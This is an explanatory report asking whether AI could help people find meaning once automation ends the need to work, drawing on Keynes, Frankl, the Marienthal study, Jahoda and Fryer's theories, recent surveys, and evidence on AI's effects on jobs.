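# Can AI systems help people find purpose as work is automated?

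## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do most of the work that people now do to stay fed and housed. Economists and psychiatrists were asking what people would do with themselves after such a change long before computers could hold a conversation. A newer argument is that AI could also help with that problem. It combines a forecast about machines, which is about a century old, with a theory of what people need. The proposed help depends on large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from text and can talk with people about almost anything, including their own lives.

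Two kinds of struggle appear in the argument. Economic struggle is the effort that people must make to secure food, housing and the other necessities of life. Existential struggle is the effort to settle who one is, what one's life is for and what is worth doing. The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI could do the labour that survival now requires.
2. People would share in the output, so that nobody would need a job in order to live.
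3. Once free of need, people would turn to questions of identity and meaning.
4. Struggle and problem-solving have driven human progress, so human effort should move from the economic struggle to the existential one.
5. AI could help people with the existential struggle as well.

The main objection is to step 5. People can eat bread they had no part in baking, but they may not be able to get a reason for living from someone else. If someone takes up an aim only because a machine proposed it, critics would call that deference, which means adopting a judgment because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. On this view, only the person can supply their own reason for living, so a machine can't do what step 5 expects of it.

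A reader can accept some of the steps and reject others. If step 1 comes true but step 2 doesn't, the result is mass poverty, which people would have to deal with before any existential struggle. If both come true, step 3 could still be false, because people might be content to spend their free decades watching television. Step 3 is also ambiguous, because "turn to" could mean that people choose to think about their lives now that they have time, or that they fall into a crisis because they have lost what organised their days. Step 4 contains a claim about history and a recommendation, and the recommendation doesn't follow from the claim. Even if hunger pushed people to invent the plough, worry about identity might not push them to invent anything.

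Discussions of the subject also tend to treat three questions as one: whether people need work, whether they need difficulty, and whether someone else can find a purpose for them. A pensioner who takes up the cello shows how these questions differ. She has no job, but learning the cello is very difficult, and a friend may have introduced her to it.

### Meaning, purpose and wellbeing

People often say that paid work provides meaning as well as income, but the economist Daniel Susskind warned in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) that they define and use the word "meaning" inconsistently. They may have in mind a sense of purpose, a chance of self-fulfilment or a direction in life. In this report, meaning in life is the sense, or the fact, that a life makes sense, matters and is directed at something worthwhile. Purpose is one component of meaning, a lasting aim that organises a person's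 choices. A man of ninety can look back on a life that made sense and mattered while having no particular aim for next year, and a teenager set on winning a chess title may still wonder whether chess matters.

The phrase "the sense, or the fact" covers a disagreement among philosophers. Some hold that a life has meaning if the person living it finds it meaningful. Others think a person can be wrong about whether their life has meaning.

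Researchers measure wellbeing in at least three ways, and the argument about AI depends on all three. Affective wellbeing is how good or bad a person feels from day to day. Evaluative wellbeing is how a person judges their life as a whole, which surveys usually measure as life satisfaction. Eudaimonic wellbeing is how much purpose, autonomy and personal growth a person has.

A junior doctor on night shifts may be tired and anxious most days, so her affective wellbeing is low. She may rate her life five out of ten because she rents a damp room and hardly sees her friends. But if she knows what her work is for and gets better at it every month, her eudaimonic wellbeing is high. If she lost her job but kept her full pay for life, her days would be more pleasant and her rating might rise to seven. Her sense of purpose might or might not survive, and a survey that measured only mood or life satisfaction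 wouldn't show which.

### Keynes and the loss of the traditional purpose

The economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) during the Depression to answer the pessimism around him. He had first presented it in 1928 as a talk to several small societies, including the Political Economy Club at Cambridge, and expanded his notes into a lecture in June 1930.

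Keynes wrote that the average person's standard of life hardly changed for some four thousand years before 1700. Invention and the accumulation of capital then raised it about fourfold in Europe and the United States, and he expected it to rise another four to eight times over the following century. He divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may be insatiable, but growth can satisfy the absolute ones, after which people would prefer to devote their energies to non-economic purposes. He thought that without major wars or a large increase in population, humanity might solve its economic problem within a hundred years, or at least come within sight of solving it.

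Keynes argued that nature had evolved human beings, with all their impulses and instincts, to solve the economic problem. If they solved it, he wrote, "mankind will be deprived of its traditional purpose". He asked, "must we not expect a general 'nervous breakdown'?" He was thinking of the wives of well-to-do men in England and the United States, whose wealth had taken away their traditional tasks and who could find nothing more amusing to do. He also pointed to the rich in general, whom he called the "advance guard" of everyone else, and judged that most of them had "failed disastrously" at the problem of leisure.

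This is one man's impression of the society he moved in and shouldn't be treated as data. The rich people he described as failing were those with an independent income but "no associations or duties or ties", which describes isolation at least as well as leisure. If the lack of ties was their problem, a job is only one of the things that could have helped them.

Keynes thought the breakdown would pass. He expected that with more experience people would use their freedom better than the rich of his day did. For ages to come everyone would still want a little work, and he suggested that fifteen hours a week would be plenty. Humanity would then face what he called its permanent problem of how to use its freedom and leisure "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

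Keynes is a source for steps 1 and 3, but a weak one for step 2, because he reasoned about people "on the average" and had little to say about how the gains would reach those who owned nothing. He comes close to opposing step 4, because he distrusted striving. He described the "purposive" man as caring more about the remote results of his actions than about the actions themselves. He complained that people had been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy", and hoped that abundance would let them stop. Redirecting that striving to a new subject would preserve the habit he wanted people to lose. He did think that others could help, since he expected people to honour those who had a gift for enjoyment and could teach them to "pluck the hour and the day".

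### Frankl and the existential vacuum

Viktor Frankl was an Austrian psychiatrist who survived four concentration camps. He founded logotherapy, a form of psychotherapy that aims to help patients find meaning in their lives. In *Man's Search for Meaning*, he used the term "existential vacuum" for the inner emptiness of people who know of no meaning worth living for.

Frankl traced the vacuum to two losses. Early in their history, human beings lost the instincts that tell an animal what to do, and more recently they have been losing the traditions that told them what they ought to do. Someone with neither may not even know what he wishes to do, and ends up copying other people or obeying them. Affluence enters Frankl's account through boredom, not as one of these two causes. He wrote that boredom was bringing psychiatrists more problems than distress was. He expected automation to make this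 worse by giving the average worker an enormous increase in leisure, which many would not know how to fill. He had already seen this happen weekly in "Sunday neurosis", the depression of people who notice how empty their lives are once the busy week is over.

Viktor Frankl's figures are less persuasive than his descriptions. He reported that 25 per cent of his European students and 60 per cent of his American students showed a more or less marked existential vacuum. He did not explain how the survey measured this, and people who sign up for lectures by a psychiatrist who writes about meaning are not a random sample.

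Frankl's closest line to step 3 is that, as the struggle for survival has subsided, a new question has emerged: "survival for what?" The quotation site Quotewise attributes it to him without giving a book or page. He made nearly the same point in the 1984 postscript to *Man's Search for Meaning*, warning that he was oversimplifying: "people have enough to live by but nothing to live for". He immediately added that some people do not have enough to live by either, and that he was thinking of the unemployed.

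In 1933, Frankl published a study of young patients with what he called "unemployment neurosis". He thought they mistakenly took being jobless to mean that they were useless, and being useless to mean that their lives were meaningless. When he persuaded them to volunteer in youth organisations, adult education or public libraries, their depression disappeared, although they were as poor and hungry as before. Frankl gives no comparison group, so some of them might have recovered anyway. Still, if his account is roughly right, the patients needed something useful to do, and it didn't have to be paid.

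Frankl was firmer than Keynes about difficulty. He wrote that people need "the striving and struggling for a worthwhile goal, a freely chosen task", and compared them to an old arch that an architect strengthens by adding to its load. This supports step 4 for individuals, but it is not evidence that struggle drives the progress of a civilisation, and Frankl did not claim that it was. He also did not think people should keep hardship for the good it does them. He insisted that meaning is possible in spite of suffering, but that when someone can remove the cause of the suffering, the meaningful thing to do is to remove it.

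Frankl also made an early version of the objection to step 5. He wrote that asking a doctor for the meaning of life is like asking a chess champion for the best move in the world, because the best move depends on the particular game and opponent. A logotherapist therefore never lets the patient hand over "the responsibility of judging". Frankl compared the therapist to an eye specialist, who helps people see the world for themselves, rather than a painter, who shows them the world as he sees it.

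Frankl's own cases are harder to classify than that comparison suggests. An elderly doctor came to him severely depressed two years after his wife's death. Frankl asked what would have happened if the doctor had died first, and the doctor answered that his wife would have suffered terribly. Frankl then pointed out that he had spared her this suffering, but now had to survive and mourn her. The doctor shook his hand and left calmly. Frankl presented this as an example of asking instead of telling, yet Frankl drew the conclusion, not the doctor. If an experienced therapist tells a patient the answer in his showpiece example, a chatbot that offers to help people find meaning will probably do the same, which raises the question of how much that matters.

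### Who makes the claim about AI now

The boldest recent claims concern step 1. In August, Robertson (2026), in *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct*, reported Musk's claim that within ten years AI and robots would do every job, mental or physical, much better than any human. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, reported that Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, told a conference in Macau on 2 December 2026 that 40 per cent of jobs would be "a very conservative estimate" of what AI will take. Ganglani also reported that language models and the agents built on them had improved faster than Lee had predicted. Both men own AI companies and gain when investors believe such claims, which is a reason for caution but does not refute them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagrees about how the change will happen. In *What will be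 left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, he argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that the jobs of the future will be radically different from today's.

Other writers start from Keynes. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Brink Lindsey argued that rich countries have already solved the economic problem as Keynes defined it, so the permanent problem has come into view. But he added that people can count on meeting their needs provided they spend decades in jobs that most of them would never choose for their own sake, yet dread losing. The economic struggle has therefore changed form but not ended.

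RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts rapid automation, gives an optimistic version of step 3, in which the end of compulsory work would let people pursue purpose more freely than ever if society stopped measuring a person's worth by economic output. The philosopher Lucas Scripter, in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026), describes a similar reply as common in the debate. He reports that its defenders say people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. Several contributors to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 5*, a collection of 17 expert responses, expect finding purpose to take more effort, and think many people will have to look for new spiritual, creative and communal forms of it.

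The writer Ruxandra Teslo doubts that step 2 would settle much. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by the AI company Anthropic, in which 64 per cent said they worried about losing jobs to AI. It also cites polling in which Americans strongly preferred new well-paid jobs to direct income support. Teslo concludes that people fear losing the whole social role through which they understand themselves, and not just the pay. That may be so, but people may also prefer jobs because they doubt that government payments would continue.

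### Which steps are empirical and which are philosophical

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence on where people disagree over these questions. The researchers used several language models to break down opinions about AI from guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into their premises. Among 120 conclusions about AI and employment, they found four chains of reasoning, from four speakers, in which job loss leads to a crisis of identity and purpose that neither income nor leisure can fully fix. Two other speakers argued that income support would make displacement acceptable and work optional. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises at the root of each disagreement. Of these premises, 47.8 per cent were forecasts, 37.8 per cent were claims about cause and effect, and only 6.7 per cent concerned values.

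That last number may be too low for this argument. Guests on one podcast don't represent the public, and across all the topics speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months also found little moral conflict. But that project was about catastrophic risk from AI, where both sides agree that extinction would be bad, and there is no such agreement about what makes a life worthwhile.

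Steps 1 and 2 are empirical forecasts, the first about technology and the second about politics, and events will eventually confirm or refute them. Whether people *ought* to share in the output is a moral question, but the argument depends only on whether they will. Step 3 is also empirical, and researchers can study it now because some people already live without needing a job. Step 4 is partly empirical and partly moral. Historians and economists can examine whether struggle has driven progress, but their findings cannot establish that people should go on struggling once they have the choice.

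Step 5 is mixed in a more awkward way. An experiment could show whether people who talk to an AI system about their lives come away with clearer and more lasting aims, but not whether those aims are their own in the sense the objection demands. The podcast study contains a similar dispute. Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness, while the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman held that real human contact is preferable. Koçak and colleagues compared the two positions and found that Huberman doubted relief from an artificial partner counted as the good Kuyda was trying to measure, though he did not contest the measured reductions in loneliness.

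## Would automation end the economic struggle?

Automation would end the economic struggle only if machines could do the work, the necessities of life became cheap, and people who earn no wages had a claim on what the machines produce. That claim could be, for example, a state payment, shares in the companies that own the machines, or support from a relative.

The importance of that claim is easy to miss in discussions of a post-work society, in which most people don't need paid work, or can't get it, because machines do most production. With the same level of automation, someone with a secure income from elsewhere doesn't need a job, while someone who has no income and can't find work is destitute.

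### How a country can grow richer while its workers grow poorer

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year. Workers receive 60 per cent of it as pay, which is called labour's share, and the rest goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and software. Automation then triples output, after inflation, while labour's share falls to 10 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
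| Labour's share | 60% | 10% |
| Total wages | 60 | 30 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 270 |

The country is three times as rich, but its workers earn half as much. Total wages would fall unless labour's share stayed at 20 per cent or more. Cheaper necessities would help those who still earn something. If food and rent halved in price relative to everything else, wages of 30 would buy as much of them as wages of 60 did before, but someone with no wage still couldn't buy any.

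In the same example, a transfer of 30 from the owners, about 11 per cent of their new income, would bring workers back to 60 and still leave the owners with six times what they had at the start. Giving workers their old 60 per cent share of the larger output would take 150, more than half of the owners' income. The owners could afford either transfer, so the difficulty is political.

Britain went through a milder version of this from 1760 to 1840, a period the historian Robert Allen named Engels' pause. As the economist Betsey Stevenson describes it in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, output per head rose, labour's share of income fell, and real wages stagnated or barely grew. The median person born as the new technology took off had finished working before they gained anything from it. Stevenson thinks AI could repeat the pattern, because software costs almost nothing to copy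 and a few firms could capture much of the value before typical wages rise.

People cite the Industrial Revolution as reassurance because wages eventually caught up. But factory owners still needed workers, who could strike or leave for a better offer. If machines could do nearly every job more cheaply, people would lose most of that bargaining power and would have to rely on their votes or property.

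*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that mass replacement of labour would call for policies such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, partly because somebody has to buy what the machines make. But the need for customers may not force owners to share their wealth, as some optimists predict it will, because owners can buy from one another and have the machines build them yachts and data centres. The paper also quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects that AI "will make a few people much richer and most people poorer" and blames capitalism for this, not the technology.

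### What machines can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether AI can do paid work. It uses 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, mostly from freelancers who had already done them for clients. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects.

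In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 17.9 per cent for the previous version and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within thirteen months, AI systems went from failing at almost all work of this kind to completing about two-fifths of it.

That doesn't mean AI can do 41 per cent of jobs, because the index counts projects, and a $50 project weighs as much as a $10,000 one. Each brief also contains everything needed to finish the project, whereas a working designer may spend days finding out what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with people. They also left out physical labour, such as picking fruit, laying bricks and lifting patients out of bed, which is a large part of the economic struggle. Progress in physical work is harder to judge. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per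 cent on a simulated robotics test, against 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, but a robot on a real building site would have to cope with conditions such as mud.

Forecasters now expect full automation sooner. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. Economists mostly expect much less. O'Neill and colleagues say this is mainly because AI researchers anticipate machines that match people at almost any intellectual task, while economists typically do not.

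Stevenson points out that people go on doing a job wherever human labour is cheaper than the technology that could replace it. A country could therefore have machines capable of every task and still have people packing boxes for very low pay.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Employers have replaced far fewer workers than the Remote Labor Index might suggest. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

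Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. The shortfall arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

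Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed American occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and then fell sharply. They argue that employment shrank later because firms had already stopped replacing people who left.

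A hiring freeze would hurt young workers most, so the age pattern alone can't settle the dispute. But a freeze that began in 2022 doesn't easily explain why the gap was still widening in mid-2026, or why the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall, though nobody yet knows how much.

Evidence from France is similar. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily perform or assist with. Contract terminations have fallen too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

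In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent shifts came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change or trade tensions with the United States. In November, a newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*).

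All of these figures describe what employers did with weaker models. The American payroll records end in June 2026, five months before Fable 5.2 doubled the previous best scores on freelance work. Firms also need time to reorganise around a new tool. The French Treasury's review *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because the technology is too recent and firms still make only modest use of it. The evidence so far suggests that AI has not ended the need for workers, but it is weak evidence about employment in 2030.

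### Why the fifteen-hour week did not come

The record so far supports Keynes's forecast about income but not his forecast about working hours. Income per person in Britain and the United States has grown more than fourfold since 1930 after inflation, which is within the range he gave. But a full-time job in a rich country still usually takes 35 to 40 hours a week.

Stevenson writes that working hours declined across rich countries over the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and that in the United States much of the twentieth-century reduction came from longer childhoods and retirements. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 47 weeks a year between the ages of 22 and 65 does about 81,000 hours of paid work. That averages about 23 hours a week from their fifteenth birthday to their death at 83. Keynes predicted 15 hours, so by this measure he was wrong by about half, which is a smaller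 miss than the usual comparison suggests. The usual comparison also ignores unpaid work. American mothers did 32 hours of housework a week in 1965, and over the following decades many women replaced some of those hours with a paid job.

Still, people could have taken far more of the gain as free time. If hourly pay has quadrupled since 1930, 12 hours of work now earns what 48 hours did then. One reason people haven't cut their hours that much is that many of the things they want are valuable because they are scarce. Economists call these positional goods. Suppose ten families want the four houses near a good school. If every family's income triples, the price of those houses will rise too, and six families will still go without. A family that cut its working week to fifteen hours would be outbid. Keynes said that such relative needs might be insatiable, but he expected people to lose interest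 in them.

Standards also rise as technology makes more possible. Stevenson writes that when washing machines and vacuum cleaners arrived, women at first spent the time they saved on whiter laundry and more elaborate meals. She expects AI to have the same early effect in offices, where employers will ask for more and better work before working hours fall.

Another explanation is that the gains were unequal. A cleaner whose rent has risen faster than her pay can't choose a shorter week. But inequality can't explain why lawyers and executives, who could most easily afford to cut their hours, so often work long ones. Many of them may like their jobs. Stevenson argues that as people become better paid, they also seek more interest and meaning from work, much as they buy more of other good things, though this fits a surgeon better than a cleaner.

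Competition for scarce goods is probably the biggest cause of the economic struggle, because it affects rich and poor alike. Automation would also do the least to remove this cause, because machines can build more houses but can't put them all in the best locations.

### Cheap necessities and early retirement

Housing is a necessity as well as a positional good, and it is central to Brink Lindsey's diagnosis in *The Permanent Problem* (2026). In a Niskanen Center essay previewing the book, Lindsey argued that digital goods have become abundant while progress in the physical world has stalled. He blames land-use rules for the cost of housing, slow permits for the delay in clean energy, and incompetent public administration for the price of roads and railways. If Lindsey is right, an AI system that designs a block of flats in an afternoon won't lower rents where the council forbids building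 it.

Businesses also don't expect AI to make things much cheaper soon. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. The firms expected greater productivity gains over the next three years and slightly fewer jobs, but no significant fall in their own selling prices. If they are right, customers will see little of the gain.

Lindsey wants housing, transport, energy and healthcare to become so cheap that people can retire comfortably after a fraction of today's working life. Many might stop working in their thirties or forties, and others would work part-time or move in and out of employment. He describes this as "graduating" from paid work rather than losing it to a machine. He prefers it to progress that consists of better jobs and more gadgets, partly because he doubts that jobs will keep improving.

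Cheaper necessities reduce the savings a household needs before it can stop working, and they let it save more each year. A household that takes home $50,000 a year, spends $40,000, and wants savings worth 25 years of spending needs $1 million. It saves $10,000 a year, so without investment returns, reaching that would take a century. If the same life cost $20,000 a year, the household would need only $500,000 and could save $30,000 a year, so it would get there in about 17 years.

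But the plan depends on wages. If automation also halved the household's pay to $25,000, it could save only $5,000 a year, and the plan would again take a century. Lindsey's plan gives people a claim on output through owning property, which they must buy with their earnings. It would work well for someone with twenty years of good employment ahead, but badly for a 22-year-old who can't get a first job.

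### Is the existential struggle a distraction?

Some critics will find it offensive to discuss a crisis of meaning while people still struggle to pay rent. The economic struggle has not ended even where machines are most advanced, and O'Neill and colleagues note that billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. Anyone who asks what people will do with their freedom is assuming that they will have it. The question also suits those who expect to own the machines, because a public debate about purpose threatens them less than one about taxes.

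The usual reply is that people often struggle for money and for purpose at the same time. The jobless young people whom Viktor Frankl treated in 1933 were hungry and also believed that they were useless. Stevenson thinks the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machinery, and the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote, were protesting about lost status and control as much as about pay. She also describes American men who lost steady work and then withdrew from their roles as partners, fathers and neighbours. Giving people in this position money would solve their economic problem but might do nothing for their sense of purpose.

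This is a good reason to study both struggles, but not to treat step 2 as settled. A person facing eviction can't put off the rent while they work out what their life is for. Most of the young Americans missing from the payroll figures were never hired, rather than losing a job to AI, so they have no redundancy pay. Few have savings, and many haven't worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance. They are also at the age when people usually find out what they are good at.

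## What does work give people besides income?

The textile mill at Marienthal, a village south-east of Vienna, shut down in stages during 1929 and early 1930, and most of the village lost its livelihood. In the winter of 1931–32, the social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team there to find out what people do when they suddenly have unlimited free time. By then, about three-quarters of the 478 families had no one in work. Many arguments about the value of work still begin with their book, *Marienthal* (1933).

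Besides interviewing people, the team collected figures on library loans, newspaper subscriptions and club memberships, wrote down what families ate, and asked villagers to record their day hour by hour. They also watched from a window, out of sight, as a hundred people walked down the main street, and noted how often each one stopped.

Unemployed mill workers had more time to read, but the library's loans fell from 3,249 books in 1929 to 1,666 in 1931, even though it had stopped charging for them. Clubs lost members, and people took less interest in politics. Two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice on their way down the street, and many couldn't say what they had done between breakfast and lunch. The women walked faster and stopped less. Many of them had lost factory jobs too, but the researchers described the women as unpaid rather than unemployed, because they still had children to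 dress and meals to make out of very little.

### Jahoda's five benefits and Fryer's objection

Jahoda later built a theory on what she had seen, most fully in *Employment and Unemployment* (1982). People take a job for the pay, but she argued that it also has five unintended benefits, which she called latent. A job gives structure to the day and week, brings social contact outside the family, gives people status and an identity, keeps them regularly active, and involves them in a collective purpose that no one could achieve alone.

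Jahoda knew that people can get some of these benefits elsewhere. A choir offers company and a collective purpose, and an allotment offers regular activity. But she thought that no other institution gave most adults all five, and that employment did so partly because it required people to turn up. People in Marienthal stopped going to the library even though it was free and nearby, which suggests why compulsion might matter. On this theory, even a dull job does some good, and a society that replaced everyone's wages would still have to replace the five other benefits of work.

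The psychologist David Fryer objected that the villagers had lost their wages as well as their work. Relief payments were small and eventually ran out. When Jahoda's team grouped families by morale, the groups with higher morale also had higher incomes. Families they called unbroken had 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, the resigned had 30, the despairing 25 and the apathetic 19. The relief rules also punished initiative, and one man lost his payments after earning a little money playing the mouth organ.

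Fryer saw people as planners, and thought unemployment harms them mainly because poverty and an uncertain future stop them from acting on their plans. In 1984 he and Roy Payne described eleven unemployed people who were short of money but coping well. They organised their days around projects they cared about, without an employer to make them turn up. Fryer and Payne chose these people because they were coping, so the study shows that some people can do without Jahoda's compulsion, but not how many.

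The two theories differ most in their predictions about someone who loses a job but keeps a secure income, roughly the position of a retired person on a good pension. Jahoda's theory predicts that this person will miss the job badly unless something else provides the same benefits. Fryer's predicts that they will mostly be fine, because they can still make plans and pay for them.

In 2001, the psychologists Creed and Macintyre tested both explanations by giving about 250 unemployed Australians questionnaires about money, the latent benefits and psychological distress. People who reported more financial strain or fewer latent benefits were more distressed, and financial strain was the strongest predictor. The study surveyed people only once, and depressed people may take a gloomier view of their finances and social lives. Still, it suggests that Jahoda was right that people miss more than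 the pay, and that Fryer was right that the loss of money hurts most. Marienthal is therefore good evidence that free time alone doesn't lead poor people to read, organise or reflect, but much weaker evidence about people with money.

### Who would stay at work without needing the money?

For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. He asked those with jobs to imagine having the money without the work. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, an AI company that supported the survey.

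Jacobs sorted 6,224 respondents into four profiles according to which aspects of a job they rated most important. Intrinsic workers put purpose, learning or contributing to society first. Community workers put belonging and the company of others first, status-driven workers put recognition first, and transactional workers put pay and benefits first.

| Profile | Share of classified workers | Would refuse 120% of pay to leave | Would do paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
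|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Transactional | 26% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Community | 23% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

The last two columns show what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. They could choose several activities, and 79 per cent of transactional workers chose some form of leisure, such as rest, hobbies or travel.

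The profiles hardly vary with income. Intrinsic workers make up 32 per cent of people in low-income households and 34 per cent in high-income ones, so professionals do not seem to be the only people who look for purpose at work. The profiles vary more between countries. In the United States 38 per cent of classified workers are transactional, compared with 19 per cent in Denmark, which has a much more generous safety net. People may think less about pay when they have less to fear from losing it, though four countries are too few to establish that.

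The transactional share of 26 per cent is probably too low. About a third of the classified workers gave their top score to two or three aspects, and Jacobs assigned each of them to whichever of those aspects the fewest people had given their top score. Top scores for pay were the most common, so someone who rated pay and purpose equally usually counted as intrinsic. If every tied worker had gone into the transactional group, it would have made up as much as 58 per cent. Jacobs reports that the main comparisons between profiles hold when people are classified in other ways.

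Jacobs then offered workers an imaginary guaranteed income in return for leaving their job. The offers started at 60 per cent of current pay and rose in steps of ten points to 120 per cent. Slightly more than half would leave for 80 per cent or less, and about three-quarters for 100 per cent or less. One in five would not leave even for 120 per cent.

A formula in the paper shows what these answers imply. The smallest payment that would persuade someone to leave is

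T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

where M is their pay, N_W is everything they value about the job except the money, and N_NW is the corresponding value of life without it. Dividing by α, the value to them of an extra unit of money, turns the difference into a sum of money. A worker who refuses 120 per cent values the job itself, compared with life outside it, at more than a fifth of their pay. But a worker who would leave for 80 per cent is willing to give up a fifth of their income to get out. Anyone who would leave for less than full pay must, leaving money aside, expect life without their job to be better than life with it. About 65 per cent of these workers would leave for 90 per cent or less.

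Even the 20 per cent refusal rate may overstate how many people love their work, because 14 per cent of the workers who care most about pay also turned down a 20 per cent rise for doing nothing. Some may have doubted that the guarantee would last, or expected a promotion. Promotion can't be the whole explanation, because workers under 30, who have most of their pay rises ahead of them, accepted lower offers on average than workers over 55. The Indian respondents, mostly urban graduates, also raise the average, since 29 per cent of them refused, compared with 16 to 18 per cent in the other three countries.

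Leaving a job also doesn't have to mean giving up work. More than half of the status-driven workers would look for other paid work or start a business, which may help explain why they accepted the lowest offers. People's answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 1950s Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss asked 401 employed American men whether they would keep working if they inherited enough to live comfortably, and 80 per cent said yes. Attitudes may have changed since then, but Morse and Weiss asked about working at all, while Jacobs asked about leaving a particular job.

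A questionnaire about jobs may also make jobs seem more central than they are. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich countries an open-ended question about what made their lives meaningful. In the typical country, 38 per cent mentioned family and 25 per cent mentioned their work.

All of Jacobs's results are stated intentions, since nobody in the survey gave up a job. This particularly limits them as a test of Jahoda's theory, because people may not notice latent benefits until they lose them. The profiles cover purpose, company and status, but Jacobs did not measure time structure or habit. Those were among the most visible losses in Marienthal, yet a mill worker in 1928 probably wouldn't have listed "a reason to get up" as a benefit of the job. The intrinsic workers who plan to volunteer may do so, or they may become less active without work, as the library's readers did.

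Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers, but might not make up for what they lose. That seems right for the committed minority. For most of the others, the answers fit at least as well with Fryer's view that people with a secure income would find something to do.

### Are many jobs pointless?

The anthropologist David Graeber thought much of today's work wasn't worth keeping. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) he argued that technology could have delivered Keynes's fifteen-hour week, but that employers had filled the time with pointless administrative and managerial posts. He called a job pointless if even the person doing it can't justify it but has to pretend otherwise, such as a receptionist employed only to make a firm look important. Graeber relied partly on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said their job made no meaningful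 contribution to the world.

Jacobs found that 81 per cent of respondents were satisfied with their jobs. This doesn't refute Graeber, because satisfaction and usefulness are different things. A receptionist may like her colleagues and her pay while knowing that nobody needs her there. Most of the workers in Jacobs's survey would also leave their jobs in return for their full pay or less, so many of the satisfied ones probably mean that their job is good compared with other jobs.

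Larger surveys provide stronger evidence against Graeber's case. The economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent used answers from about 100,000 workers in 47 countries and found that 8 per cent thought their job socially useless, while another 17 per cent had doubts. Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell found that only about 5 per cent of European workers in 2015 said they rarely or never did useful work, down from about 8 per cent in 2005. Cleaners and refuse collectors, whose work is plainly necessary, were among those most likely to say this. Soffia, Wood and Burchell attribute this to bad management and lack of respect, which can make useful work feel useless. Jobs like those Graeber described exist, but they seem to be much rarer than he thought.

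Both sides of the wider debate generalise too much. According to *Envisioning the Future of Work* (Spencer, 2026), mainstream economists treat work as meaningful and want technology to complement it, while post-work writers regard work under capitalism as always meaningless and want to automate all of it. But *Work and meaning in the age of AI* finds that the link between work and meaning varies greatly among today's workers and over time.

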